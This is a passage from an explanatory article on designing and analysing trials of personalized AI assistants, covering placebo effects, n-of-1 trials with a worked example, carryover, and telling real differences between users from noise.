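In the first two rows, both groups did significantly better than the generic group. In the last two, only the group with the right profile did, although the third row was borderline. The paper's main text emphasizes the last row, where the p-values are 0.03 for the right profile and 0.21 for the wrong one. A reader could easily conclude that the right profile helped and the wrong one did not.

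That conclusion doesn't follow, because each test compares a profile group with the generic group and neither compares the profile groups with each other. Suppose an advantage has to exceed 1.9 points to be significant. If one version gains 2.0 points and another 1.8, only the first is significant, yet they differ by 0.2. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern wrote a 2006 paper about this mistake. In the last row of the table, the two estimates differ by 1.0, which is less than the standard error of either.

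The last row is also easy to misread because its figures describe a person with none of the 21 marketing skills on the researchers' list, while every participant had at least four. For someone with the average of 7.5 skills, the estimated advantage of the right profile is 2.4 − 0.23 × 7.5, or about 0.7 points, which is close to the main result.

Kelley and colleagues don't directly test whether campaign quality differed between the two profile groups, but the first row allows a rough test. The difference is 0.59 − 0.56 = 0.03 points. If scores varied about equally in all three groups, its standard error is about 0.22, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to +0.5. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the right profile improved the campaigns more than the wrong one, but it can't rule out a benefit nearly as large as the advantage over the generic version.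 The researchers did directly compare the wording of the assistants' replies and found no significant difference between the two profile groups.

One reason may be that the wrong profiles were similar to participants' own. The two had an average text similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical, and both described people with similar kinds of jobs. The wrong-profile group may also have had an advantage by chance, because 43 percent of its members had a graduate degree, compared with about 24 percent in the other two groups.

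The advantage over the generic version has several possible explanations besides fit. Both profile versions included extra instructions, such as matching the user's level of expertise and challenging or supporting them. A profile of any marketing worker may also prompt more expert suggestions. The advantage is also less certain among human judges. Two hundred managers, consultants and market researchers compared pairs of campaigns from the generic and right-profile groups and leaned toward the right-profile ones, but not significantly (p = 0.14). They saw no campaigns from the wrong-profile group.

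### How to separate fit from belief

A trial can separate the benefit of tailoring from the effect of believing a system is tailored if researchers control both what users believe and what they get. They should start by hiding which version each user has. All users fill in the same intake form, see the same interface and read the same neutral description, such as "You will use one of several versions of this assistant."

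The next step is to give some users their own profile and others somebody else's, with identical instructions. If the borrowed profile is too similar to the user's own, there will be little difference to detect, but if it is too different, users will notice, for example when the assistant mistakes them for a nurse. One solution is to match profiles on obvious facts, such as occupation, and let them differ on what the personalization is supposed to use, such as how much detail a person wants. The people whose profiles are reused have to agree to it, and researchers should remove anything that could identify them.

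A generic group is still necessary because a wrong profile can do harm. If Ana finishes three minutes sooner with her own profile than with Ben's, her profile may have saved her three minutes, or Ben's may have slowed her down by three. Comparing both with the generic version shows which explanation is closer to the truth.

Researchers can measure the effect of belief itself by separately varying whether users are told a system is tailored and whether it actually is. Alcohol researchers have long used this approach, called the balanced placebo design, in which some people who expect vodka and tonic receive only tonic. The table shows invented results for the weekly report, with the minutes left at the end and a usefulness rating from 1 to 7.

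| What users hear | Own profile | Another user's profile |
|---|---|---|
| "This version is tailored to you" | 28 minutes, rating 5.8 | 24 minutes, rating 5.6 |
| "This is the standard version" | 26 minutes, rating 5.0 | 24 minutes, rating 4.8 |

Here the right profile raises the rating by only 0.2 points, while the claim of tailoring raises it by 0.8. The right profile saves 4 minutes when users believe the assistant is tailored to them and 2 when they don't, or 3 on average. The claim saves 2 minutes with the right profile and none with the wrong one. That could happen if people follow advice more readily when they think it is meant for them, which saves time only when the advice is good. Researchers who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right would find a gain of a full rating point and might attribute all of it to the right profile.

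This design requires giving some participants false information. Participants can agree beforehand that some of what they are told may be inaccurate, and researchers can explain everything afterwards. *What techniques might be used to harness placebo effects in non-malignant pain*, a literature review and survey, reports that some patients find such advance consent acceptable.

Researchers should also ask users which version they think they had, how sure they are and why. They should ask early on and again at the end, because a user who did well may guess "personalized" for that reason alone, and then compare the answers across groups. In the marketing experiment, most users in both profile groups felt that the assistant was tailored to them. As guesses about whose profile the assistant was using, those answers would have been right only about half the time. The wrong profile was therefore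 a good placebo, because it created the same impression as the user's own profile.

Finally, whoever scores the outcome should not know which condition the user was in. Ana's manager can count corrections without knowing which version she used, and software can record her time. Blind scoring removes the scorer's bias, but Ana's report will still be better if she works harder because she believes in the assistant.

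Even with all these steps, a study can't identify which users in the personalized group are satisfied because they believe the system is tailored to them. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors can't tell which patients on a real treatment would have responded to a placebo.

### When users can tell

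Some personalization is impossible to hide. An assistant with memory may ask Ana how her presentation went, and she can ask it what information it has about her. Both personalized groups in the DeepMind trial noticed the personalization.

Psychedelic drug trials have a similar problem, because participants can usually tell whether they took the drug. People who realize they got the placebo may be disappointed and do worse than they otherwise would, according to *How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025). That makes the drug look better without helping anyone who took it. Users who signed up to try an assistant that remembers them could react the same way if they are given one that doesn't.

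One remedy is to make the comparison version look just as personal. It could greet the user by name and mention last week's report, but give the same advice it would give anyone. Comparing it with the full version shows how much the tailored advice adds. This works poorly if the visible personalization itself helps, for example if remembering last week's report saves the user from explaining it again. In that case, researchers can measure users' expectations before the first session, rely on outcomes that belief is less likely to change, and describe their result as the combined effect of personalization and of knowing about it. Adjusting statistically for expectations does not replace blinding, because people who expect more may differ in other ways, such as how willing they are to persist with new software.

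### When belief is itself a benefit

Removing the effect of belief is not always the right goal. Ana will know whether personalization is on when she decides whether to keep it, so a comparison in which she knows the condition is closer to her real choice. If she benefits from feeling understood, she would lose that benefit by turning personalization off. This matters most when the outcome is an experience, such as comfort or confidence. When participants reported less pain with the sham machine, the pain they felt was the outcome of interest, and the researchers had no better measure of it than those reports.

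A developer deciding whether to collect personal data needs to know whether the data itself produces the benefit. If somebody else's profile would please Ana just as much, her data adds nothing, and she gives up privacy for a benefit that comes from being told the assistant is personalized. Believing that an assistant is tailored can also do harm when it makes people trust bad advice. In the marketing experiment, users with their own profile trusted the assistant more than users of the generic version did, which is an advantage only if the assistant is trustworthy.

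Researchers should check that any benefit from believing a system is tailored lasts before counting it. In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, ratings of performance fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale once people had done the puzzles, both with and without the sham AI. Ratings remained higher with the sham AI, but the session took only about 40 minutes. A user who discovers after a month that the "personal" advice is the same for everyone may lose both the benefit and her trust in the developer. Doctors who want to use placebo effects honestly have tried giving people dummy pills and telling them what they are. Researchers could similarly tell users accurately what an assistant knows about them and how it uses that information, then measure any benefit that remains.

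## Running a randomized trial with a single user

In an n-of-1 trial, Ana switches repeatedly, in random order, between the personalized and generic versions of the assistant. She could run it herself with a timer and a coin, but the result will be more trustworthy if a colleague helps.

### Where the method comes from and what it requires

In everyday practice, a doctor prescribes a drug, waits to see whether the patient improves, and tries another if not. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) describes these "trials of therapy" as a long-established part of medicine. Their results are easy to misread. The patient might have recovered anyway, might feel better because he expects to, or might exaggerate his improvement to please the doctor.

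Lancelot Hogben and Myre Sim presented a more rigorous version to physicians in 1953. According to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025), the method had no effective advocate for another thirty years, until Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University. In 1986, *Determining Optimal Therapy* (Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues) proposed randomizing treatments within a single patient and reported a trial with one asthma patient. Typically, the patient goes through several pairs of periods, taking the drug in one period of each pair and a placebo in the other. The order is random, and neither patient nor doctor knows which is which. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published trials of this kind. Experimental psychologists were using similar designs long before 1986.

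The method suits only chronic, fairly stable conditions, because large natural ups and downs would hide the treatment's effect. The treatment also has to start working quickly and stop working soon after the patient stops taking it. Chronic pain and poor sleep often qualify, but an infection that clears up within a week does not.

For an assistant, this means the task has to recur in a similar form, and personalization has to help on the day Ana uses it and stop helping when she switches it off. An assistant that remembers how she likes her daily summaries could qualify, but one that teaches her statistics would not, because she keeps what she has learned. It should also be unclear which version is better for her. If nearly everyone gains a lot from personalization, she can skip the trial and turn it on.

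### Setting up the trial

Ana's weekly report is a poor choice of task, because eight pairs of weeks would take almost four months. But she also summarizes customer complaints every working day. She could test personalization on that task as follows:

1. Choose the task and one primary outcome. Ana summarizes 20 complaints a day and records how many minutes it takes. Keeping the number fixed prevents a busy day from counting against whichever version she happens to be using.
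2. Set the length of each period. One day is enough if the effect is immediate. Longer periods give slower effects time to appear, but she then gets fewer comparisons per month.
3. Randomize the order within pairs. Two neighboring working days form a pair, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the personalized version. A colleague should toss the coin and set up the assistant, so that Ana can't save her favorite version for an easy day.
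4. Freeze the model. An update halfway through would change both versions, and possibly the difference between them. Developers who access a model through a programming interface can often select a dated version, but consumer apps may change without notice. The system prompt and settings should stay the same too.
5. Isolate the memory store. The personalized version begins each of its days with the same saved copy of Ana's memory. The generic version can't read that copy, and nothing Ana says to the generic version goes into it.
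6. Allow a washout, a gap in which the effects of one version can fade before the other begins, if those effects are likely to last overnight.
7. Record every outcome on the same day, and decide beforehand what to do about missed days. If Ana is ill on the second day of a pair, for instance, she repeats the whole pair.
8. Fix the stopping point. Ana chooses the number of pairs before the first coin toss and does not analyze the results until she has completed them.

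De Carvalho and colleagues write that n-of-1 trials reduce concerns about placebo effects because the participant receives every treatment, but this holds only if she can't tell the treatments apart. If Ana knows when personalization is on and expects it to help, her expectations will change with the version.

### Carryover through the software and the user

Carryover is an effect of one condition that persists into the next period and distorts the comparison. With drugs, a common cause is that some of the drug remains in the body, and doctors can often estimate how long it takes to clear. An assistant's effects can persist in the software or in the user.

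Suppose on Monday Ana tells the generic version that her manager wants the most serious complaints first. If the assistant saves this conversation to her memory, the personalized version will have that information on Tuesday, and she will credit personalization with something she explained the day before. If memory stays on during the generic days, she is comparing the personalized version with itself. Waiting between versions doesn't help, because stored text doesn't fade. Separate accounts solve the problem immediately, provided Ana doesn't carry files between them. If she uses Tuesday's personalized summary as a template on Wednesday, Wednesday is no longer a fair test of the generic version.

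If Ana restores the same copy of the memory every time, the trial tests the memory as it was at the start and may understate what it could do after months of growth. But if the memory grows during the trial, she is testing a different assistant in the last week than in the first. Testing an assistant that keeps adapting requires a different trial design.

Ana's own learning is harder to undo. If she learns from the personalized version that grouping complaints by product saves time, she will do the same on generic days. For a washout, she could work without any assistant for a day between versions, or use each version for two days and count only the second. Either would roughly double the length of the trial. A washout can't make her forget a good technique, but it helps with habits that fade quickly, such as giving very short instructions because yesterday's assistant already had the format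 stored.

Lasting lessons usually make the two versions look more alike, because the user also benefits from them on generic days. Dependence can make the versions look more different. Suppose Ana gradually forgets how to organize a summary, or how to explain to an assistant what she needs, because the personalized version handles it for her. She becomes slower on generic days, which increases the calculated time savings and makes a harm of personalization look like a benefit.

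Switching back and forth is therefore the wrong way to test for skill loss or dependence. One-day periods are also too short for a skill to decay, and any skill Ana lost before the trial affects her under both versions. In an extreme example from Piccininni and colleagues, two vaccines each give lifelong immunity, so someone who has received the first can no longer show how well the second would have worked. To find out whether personalization erodes skills, researchers need to assign each group of users to a different version for months, then have everyone do the task without an assistant.

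### Eight pairs of days

Suppose Ana completes eight pairs, or 16 working days, without a washout. The table gives invented times in minutes. Positive values in the "Saved" column mean she was faster with personalization.

| Pair | Version used first | Generic | Personalized | Saved | Saved minus mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generic | 52 | 46 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | Personalized | 40 | 42 | −2 | −5 | 25 |
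| 3 | Personalized | 49 | 40 | 9 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | Generic | 36 | 32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Personalized | 31 | 36 | −5 | −8 | 64 |
| 6 | Generic | 44 | 36 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | Generic | 38 | 35 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Personalized | 38 | 37 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Total | | 328 | 304 | 24 | 0 | 164 |

The calculation has four steps:

- The mean saving is 24/8 = 3.0 minutes.
- The standard deviation of the savings is √(164/7) = 4.84 minutes. The divisor is 7, one less than the number of pairs, because the mean comes from the same data.
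- The standard error of the mean is 4.84/√8 = 1.71 minutes.
- The 95 percent confidence interval is 3.0 ± 2.365 × 1.71, or about −1.0 to 7.0 minutes. The multiplier 2.365 comes from the t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only eight values.

Ana's best estimate is that personalization saves her 3 minutes a day, but the data are also compatible with her saving 7 minutes or losing 1.

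A sign-flip test relies on the coin tosses and doesn't require the savings to follow any particular distribution. If the choice of version made no difference to Ana's times, she would have taken 52 minutes on one day of the first pair and 46 on the other whatever the coin showed. The coin would only have determined which time was labeled "personalized", so the saving of 6 minutes could just as easily have been −6. The same is true of every pair, so the eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs.

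The p-value is the share of these patterns with a total at least as far from zero as the actual total of 24. If all eight savings were positive, they would add up to 38. Changing a saving from plus to minus lowers the total by twice its size, so the total is 24 or more only if the savings with a minus sign add up to 7 or less. This happens in 18 patterns, including the one with no minus signs and the one with minus signs on the 3 and the 4. By symmetry, another 18 patterns have totals of −24 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 36/256, or 0.14. If personalization did nothing for Ana, a total at least this far from zero would occur about one time in seven.

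With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so a trial needs at least six pairs before it can reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Ana doesn't have to base her decision on that threshold. The 3-minute difference is a reasonable basis for leaving personalization on if she doesn't mind the assistant storing her data, but it is only weak evidence that she should share data she would rather keep private.

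The table also shows why it helps to pair the days. Ana's average time across both versions fell from about 42 minutes in the first four pairs to 37 in the last four, perhaps because of practice. If she had used the generic version for eight days and then the personalized one for eight, this improvement alone would have looked like a 5-minute saving from personalization. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because it compares days on which Ana had similar amounts of practice. If she ignored the pairs and compared the eight generic days with the eight personalized ones, the standard error would be 2.9 minutes instead of 1.7.

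### How many pairs to plan for

A trial's power is its probability of producing a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the usual approximation for the number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

With a standard deviation of 4.84 minutes and an effect of 3 minutes, n is 20.4, so Ana would need about 21 pairs, or 42 working days. A more exact calculation based on the t-distribution adds about two pairs. With eight pairs, she would detect a true saving of 3 minutes about a third of the time.

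This calculation uses the estimate from the first trial as the true effect, although that estimate could easily be too high or too low. It is better to plan for the smallest saving that would matter to Ana. If that is 2 minutes, she needs 46 pairs, which is more than four months of work. Reducing the variation may be easier. If she cut the standard deviation from 4.84 to 3.4 minutes by working at the same hour each day and choosing similar complaints, she would need half as many pairs.

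Ana shouldn't keep running the trial until she likes the result. Her average saving was 4.3 minutes after three pairs, 2.4 after five and 3.0 after eight, so an enthusiast could have stopped at three pairs and a skeptic at five. Repeated testing also makes a false positive more likely. If there is no real effect, someone who tests at the 5 percent level five times, at equal intervals during a trial, has about a 14 percent chance of getting a significant result at least once.

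### What the calculation assumes

Piccininni and colleagues set out the assumptions under which a simple difference in means correctly estimates the average effect for one person. In Ana's trial, they amount to the following:

- Consistency: when Ana uses a version, her recorded time is the potential outcome for that version. This requires "the personalized version" to mean the same thing throughout the trial, which is one reason to freeze the model.
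- No carryover: her time on a given day depends on that day's version, and not on the versions she used before.
- Stationarity: her expected time with each version stays the same from day to day. In symbols, E[Yₖ(a) | U] is equal on every day k, where a is the version and U is everything stable about Ana that affects her times.

Piccininni and colleagues also assume that the participant follows the schedule. If Ana turns personalization on during a day assigned to the generic version because she is in a hurry, the comparison no longer estimates the effect of using one version rather than the other.

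If the day-to-day variation in Ana's times is the same under both versions, the variance of the estimate is approximately σ²/(tα(1 − α)), where σ² is the variance of her times with either version, t is the number of days, and α is the share of days with personalization. The variance is smallest when α is one half, so she should use both versions equally often. If she used the personalized version on only 4 of the 16 days, the standard error would be about 15 percent larger than with an even split.

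Under these assumptions, the order of the versions doesn't have to be random. But Ana's times fell during the trial, which violates stationarity, so the coin is useful. Even if her times drift, random order in a design like hers makes the difference in means an unbiased estimate of her average effect over the days of the trial, but it doesn't remove carryover.

Ana can look for carryover by comparing the pairs according to which version came first. She saved an average of 5.25 minutes in the four pairs that began with the generic version, but only 0.75 in the four that began with the personalized one. Techniques from the personalized days may have helped her on the generic days that followed, in which case the overall estimate of 3.0 minutes is probably too low. She may instead have got faster each day, which favors whichever version comes second. In that case the estimate is sound, because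 each version came second four times. The gap of 4.5 minutes may also be due to chance, since its standard error is 3.2 minutes. Ana can't distinguish between these explanations with so few pairs. Piccininni and colleagues warn that a test for changes over time can have low power, so passing it doesn't confirm the assumptions.

They also show how to allow for carryover in the analysis, if it directly affects only the next measurement and the researcher has recorded the other changing influences on the outcome. This requires much more data and a schedule that includes each condition at least twice in a row. They reanalyzed trials of an acne gel in which two people alternated between two days without the gel and two days with it, for 16 days. Five raters scored shuffled photographs from 0 for no visible acne to 1 for fully covered skin. The gel appeared to reduce one person's score by 0.094,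 with a 95 percent interval from 0.040 to 0.148. The other person's score was 0.081 higher with the gel, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.175. Allowing for carryover did not change the conclusions.

Each person took three photographs a day, for a total of 48 measurements over only four treatment cycles. These measurements were not independent, because a person's skin looks much the same at lunch as it did at breakfast. De Carvalho and colleagues warn that ordinary t-tests can mislead when successive measurements are correlated in this way. Measuring five of Ana's summaries a day instead of one would make each day's average more precise, but it could not replace additional pairs of days.

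Finally, the trial's result can guide future decisions only if stationarity continues after the trial. With an assistant, it may last only until the developer releases a new model. Ana can keep timing herself after choosing a version and repeat the trial if her times change noticeably.

### Whether offering such trials improves outcomes

An n-of-1 trial can answer a person's question correctly without making that person better off. To test whether such trials are worth offering, researchers have to randomize who is offered one. Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues did this in the PREEMPT study, reported in *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (2018), with 215 people in northern California who had been in pain for at least six weeks.

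*The PREEMPT study* is the protocol for a trial in which patients in the n-of-1 group and their clinicians chose two treatment plans to compare. A phone app reminded patients which treatment to take each day and asked daily questions about pain and side effects. Patients and clinicians then reviewed the results and agreed on a long-term plan. The control group received usual care.

The primary outcome was how much pain interfered with daily life after six months, on a scale from 41 to 78. Both groups improved, the n-of-1 group by 1.36 points more than the control group, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.91 points better to 0.19 points worse (p = 0.09). Kravitz told Healio (2018), a medical news site, that "the primary outcome failed, contrary to our expectations." Among the secondary outcomes, only shared decision-making about medication was significantly better in the n-of-1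 group. Even so, 88 percent of patients in that group agreed that the app could help people like them manage their pain.

A small benefit remains possible, and the study recruited fewer people than the 244 planned. But a 2021 review chapter by Mirza, Vohra and colleagues reports that the few small trials comparing the n-of-1 approach with conventional care had not shown important benefits either.

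Several reasons are plausible. If a patient's two treatments work about equally well, even a perfect trial can't improve her choice. If they differ but the trial is short, she may pick the less effective one. Usual care also includes informal trial and error, through which patients may discover many of the large differences. And patients may not act on their results. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* analyzed the 87 participants who finished their trial, received their results and completed questionnaires before and after, and found that preferences did not always shift in the expected direction.

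A developer who wants to build such trials into an assistant should therefore test whether offering them helps users. The developer could offer the trial to a random half of interested users and, some months later, compare the results of everyone in both halves. For a user like Ana, the possible gain of 3 minutes a day also has to be worth eight weeks of timing her work.

### Trials with AI systems

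In *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) propose combining n-of-1 trials with large AI models trained on health data. They argue that such models find patterns across populations but usually lack evidence about how a particular patient would respond to each treatment. In their proposal, a model ranks the possible treatments, and the patient tests the promising but uncertain ones in an n-of-1 trial. The results then update the model's recommendations for that patient, and the raw data stay on the patient's device. They also suggest testing an AI assistant the same way, for example by alternating between responses with and without memory.

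Konigorski and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary patient rather than a real trial. She has 12 migraine days a month and tries magnesium, regular sleep and a placebo for two periods of two weeks each. In the example, the result is a 90 percent probability that magnesium prevents at least two of her migraine days a month.

Such confidence would have to come largely from the model's prior prediction. If each day independently carries a 40 percent chance of migraine, then after two periods of each condition, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of almost four days a month, about twice the benefit in question. An n-of-1 trial this short could do little to correct a wrong prediction about her. The outcomes listed for testing assistants also include satisfaction and engagement, which can both rise without benefiting the user.

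A coaching experiment shows how carryover can arise. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) built three versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that encouraged people to walk more. The versions differed in empathy, but all three were personalized, so the study does not test personalization. Participants switched versions every week for six weeks. Of the 33 people who started, 13 remained in the analysis.

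People averaged 4,741 daily steps with the non-empathetic version, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one, and these differences were not significant. Steps rose during the study whichever version people used. The researchers recognized that a conversation with one version might affect how people responded to the next, so they also compared changes from the first to the last day of each week, which did not differ significantly either. This comparison doesn't remove carryover, because the starting point for each week still depends on the week before.

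The schedule made the carryover problem worse. Participants started with different versions but then went through them in the same cycle, so the standard version always followed the non-empathetic one, and the most empathetic version always followed the standard one. Any lasting effect of one version would therefore have raised or lowered the results of the same next version every time. A random order would have avoided this consistent bias. The chatbot's memory may also have caused carryover. The chatbot used summaries of earlier sessions to choose topics, and participants had only one introductory session for all six weeks, so each version probably used information that people had given to the others.

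It is unclear whether anyone has published an n-of-1 trial of a general-purpose assistant. Konigorski and colleagues describe none, and the coaching study used a specialized chatbot and analyzed its participants as a group. Researchers could pool many trials to study how users differ, but even one careful trial would be informative if others could check how it was done.

Medical researchers have a checklist for this purpose, called CENT 2015, which adapts the general reporting standards for randomized trials. According to *N-of-1 trials*, an article on the method's role in personalized medicine, authors should report:

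- the planned number and length of periods, and any washout
- whether they adapted the design to the participant
- how they measured the outcome, and how valid and reliable that measure is
- how they generated a random order
- how the analysis handled carryover, changes over time and correlation between one person's measurements
- any departure from the plan, including periods the participant did not complete

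*SPIRIT extension and elaboration for n-of-1 trials* (Porcino, Shamseer and colleagues, 2020) is a companion checklist for the protocol that researchers write before the trial. Psychologists have a similar checklist for behavioral experiments, *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*. For a trial of an assistant, a useful report would also give the exact model version, both system prompts, the size and date of the saved memory, and whether the user could tell which version of the assistant she was using.

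## Telling lasting differences between users from noise

Suppose 100 users each complete a trial like Ana's, with eight pairs of days and the same standard error, 1.71 minutes, and that personalization saves each of them exactly 1 minute a day. Their estimates will still differ, because everyone has good and bad days. If the estimates are normally distributed, about 28 users will appear to lose time and about 12 will appear to save 3 minutes or more. A developer could wrongly conclude that personalization harms more than a quarter of users and works especially well for an eighth of them.

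### Counting responders

Medical researchers make this mistake when they divide patients into "responders" and "non-responders". Senn gives the example of 32 asthma patients who try two drugs, salmeterol and salbutamol. The outcome is how much air a patient can breathe out in one second, and doctors consider a difference of 200 milliliters relevant. If 24 patients do at least that much better on salmeterol, this doesn't show that the drug is superior for three patients in four.

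But each patient's difference comes from two noisy measurements. If the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 100 milliliters, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 100, or about 141 milliliters. Even if salmeterol were better by 250 milliliters for every patient, 36 percent would miss the threshold by chance.

As in the paracetamol example, thresholds can also make a small effect on everyone look like a large one for a few people. Among the 100 users who truly save 1 minute, about 28 have estimates of 2 minutes or more. If a new feature saves everyone another half minute, that number rises to about 39. A developer who counts anyone with an estimate of at least 2 minutes as a beneficiary could announce 11 new beneficiaries, although the feature saved every user the same 30 seconds. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*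 warns of the same problem in trials of Alzheimer's drugs. In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, Senn (2018) recommends dropping the word "responder" and reporting the actual measurements.

### Repeating the comparison in the same people

To find out whether the 24 asthma patients have anything lasting in common, researchers have to repeat the comparison with the same 32 people. The table shows the expected results in two extreme cases.

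| Explanation | Respond both times | Respond once | Never respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is a lasting trait | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| Response is pure chance | 18 | 12 | 2 |

In the second case, every patient has a 75 percent chance of responding each time, so 0.75 × 0.75 × 32 = 18 patients respond twice. In both cases, 24 patients respond in any one round, so a single round can't distinguish the two cases.

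In a repeated crossover trial, each person receives both treatments more than once. Such a trial can show whether an assistant's benefit recurs in the same users. A developer who tries to predict which users benefit without first checking this may be trying to predict noise.

In a 2014 conference talk, *Mastering variation*, Senn observed that drug companies and regulators were convinced that response to treatment depends strongly on the individual, but said "the truth is that nobody knows". The follow-up article, also called *Mastering variation* (2016), concludes that this belief lacks sound statistical evidence.

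A repeated crossover trial in Sweden has since supplied such evidence for blood pressure drugs. *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) randomized 280 people with mildly high blood pressure to take four common drugs in different orders, with two of the drugs repeated. Treatment periods typically lasted eight weeks. The best drug differed from person to person by much more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). If doctors could find out which drug works best for each person, prescribing it could lower systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by a further 4.4 mm Hg on average.

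The results depended on which drugs the researchers compared. People differed in whether lisinopril or amlodipine suited them better, but the trial ruled out large differences of this kind between lisinopril and candesartan, which act on the same hormone system. Similarly, evidence that some users need brief answers and others detailed ones would not show that some need a formal tone and others a casual one.

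Repeated crossovers are rare in medicine because they are long and expensive. Norbury and Seymour add that the effects of some treatments, such as psychotherapy, may not wash out between periods. Carryover is also a problem when testing assistants, but time is less of one. A medical trial with six eight-week periods takes nearly a year, while Ana's eight pairs took 16 working days.

### Measuring how much users differ

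Because each of the 100 users completes eight pairs, their trials already contain the necessary repetition. Araujo and colleagues describe a model for such data. In slightly simplified notation, the saving of user i in pair r is

dᵢᵣ = T + δᵢ + ξᵢᵣ

T is the average effect, δᵢ is the lasting difference between this user's effect and the average, and ξᵢᵣ is the noise in that pair. Statisticians call the model hierarchical because it has two levels: users vary around the average, and each user's pairs vary around that user's own effect. If δ has variance ψ², ξ has variance ω², and each user completes k pairs, then

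variance of the estimated effects = ψ² + ω²/k

The last term, the sampling variance, is the square of the standard error. Researchers can calculate it from how much each user's savings vary from pair to pair, then subtract it to find ψ², the true variance between users.

Suppose the 100 estimates have a mean of 1 minute and a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes:

- The variance of the estimates is 2.5² = 6.25.
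- The sampling variance is 1.71² = 2.92.
- The true variance between users is 6.25 − 2.92 = 3.33, so the true standard deviation is about 1.8 minutes.
- The reliability of the estimates is 3.33/6.25 = 0.53.

Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from lasting differences between users. Here it is only slightly more than half.

If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 29 percent of these users actually lose time with personalization, and about 34 percent have estimates below zero. When everyone gained exactly 1 minute, no one lost time, but 28 percent still had estimates below zero. The share of users with negative estimates is therefore almost useless for telling the two cases apart.

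The estimate of the true variance is uncertain. With 100 users, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.4 to 2.3 minutes, even if the sampling variance is known exactly. With 20 users and the same results, it would run from 0.8 to 3.2 minutes.

Recruiting more users can't replace repeating the comparison with each user. If 800 users completed one pair each, the standard error of the average effect would be 0.18 minutes, compared with 0.25 for 100 users with eight pairs each, but researchers couldn't separate ψ² from ω². Araujo and colleagues also warn against analyzing the 800 pairs from 100 users as if they were independent. This analysis would give a standard error of about 0.18, which is too small for conclusions about users in general. It is acceptable only for narrower questions, such as whether personalization has any effect at all.

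### Shrinkage and regression to the mean

Suppose one user's trial shows a saving of 7 minutes. Users with such high estimates tend to have both a large true effect and good luck, so 7 is probably too high. A better estimate starts from the average of 1 minute and adds only the reliable part of the difference:

1 + 0.53 × (7 − 1) = 4.2 minutes

This adjustment is called shrinkage. In the model above, the reliability is kψ²/(kψ² + ω²), so the more pairs a user completes, the less the estimate shrinks. The best estimate for a new user with no pairs is the average. The table uses the same variances as before.

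| Pairs per user | Standard error | Reliability | Shrunken estimate for a user measured at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 minutes | 0.12 | 1.7 minutes |
| 8 | 1.7 minutes | 0.53 | 4.2 minutes |
| 28 | 0.9 minutes | 0.80 | 5.8 minutes |

Ana's own estimate of 3.0 minutes would shrink to about 2.1.

Data from other users can improve the estimate of one user's effect. If a developer ignored Ana's trial and assumed that her effect equals the average, the typical error would be 1.8 minutes, the true standard deviation between users. Using only her eight pairs gives a typical error of 1.7 minutes, and combining them with the average reduces it to about 1.2. Senn mentions a similar result for pain scores and cholesterol, where the average of all participants can predict a person's level better than a single measurement of that person.

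If the user measured at 7 minutes repeats the trial, the result will probably be closer to 4.2, although nothing about the user or the assistant has changed. This is regression to the mean, and it can mislead a developer who selects users by their results. On average, the ten users with the highest estimates appear to save 5.4 minutes but would save about 3.3 in a second trial, so the developer might think the novelty had worn off. The ten with the lowest estimates appear to lose an average of 3.4 minutes but would lose only about 1.3 the second time. If the developer had changed the assistant for them between the trials, the change would look like a success even if it did nothing. To test the change properly, the developer should give it to a randomly chosen half of the users who did badly.

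Shrinkage reduces errors across the whole group, but it can make the estimate worse for an unusual user. If personalization meets a rare need for one user in 100, such as the need for an assistant that remembers a complicated disability, shrinkage will remove much of that user's large gain from the estimate, as if it were luck. The formula also assumes that the average effect and ψ² are known, although researchers usually have to estimate both. A user whose result seems too large to fit the model should complete more pairs, so that her own data count for more.

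### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Most trials have no repeated comparisons, so some researchers compare the spread of outcomes between groups instead. They usually use the variability ratio, which is the treated group's standard deviation divided by the control group's.

Winkelbeiner, Leucht and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of differences in individual treatment response in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, calculated this ratio for 52 trials of antipsychotic drugs with 15,360 patients. It was 0.97 (95 percent confidence interval 0.95 to 0.99), so outcomes varied slightly less with the drugs. They concluded that it is reasonable to assume the average effect for an individual patient, but they could not rule out that some subsets of patients respond differently.

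In 2019, Martin Plöderl and Michael Hengartner found nearly equal variability in antidepressant trials. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, made the same kind of comparison and found no sign of greater variability with the drugs.

Equal spread does not imply equal effects, as case B showed with Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan. The reason is clear from the formula for the variance of a sum. The outcome with treatment is the outcome without it plus the individual effect, so

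σ₁² = σ₀² + σ_τ² + 2ρσ₀σ_τ

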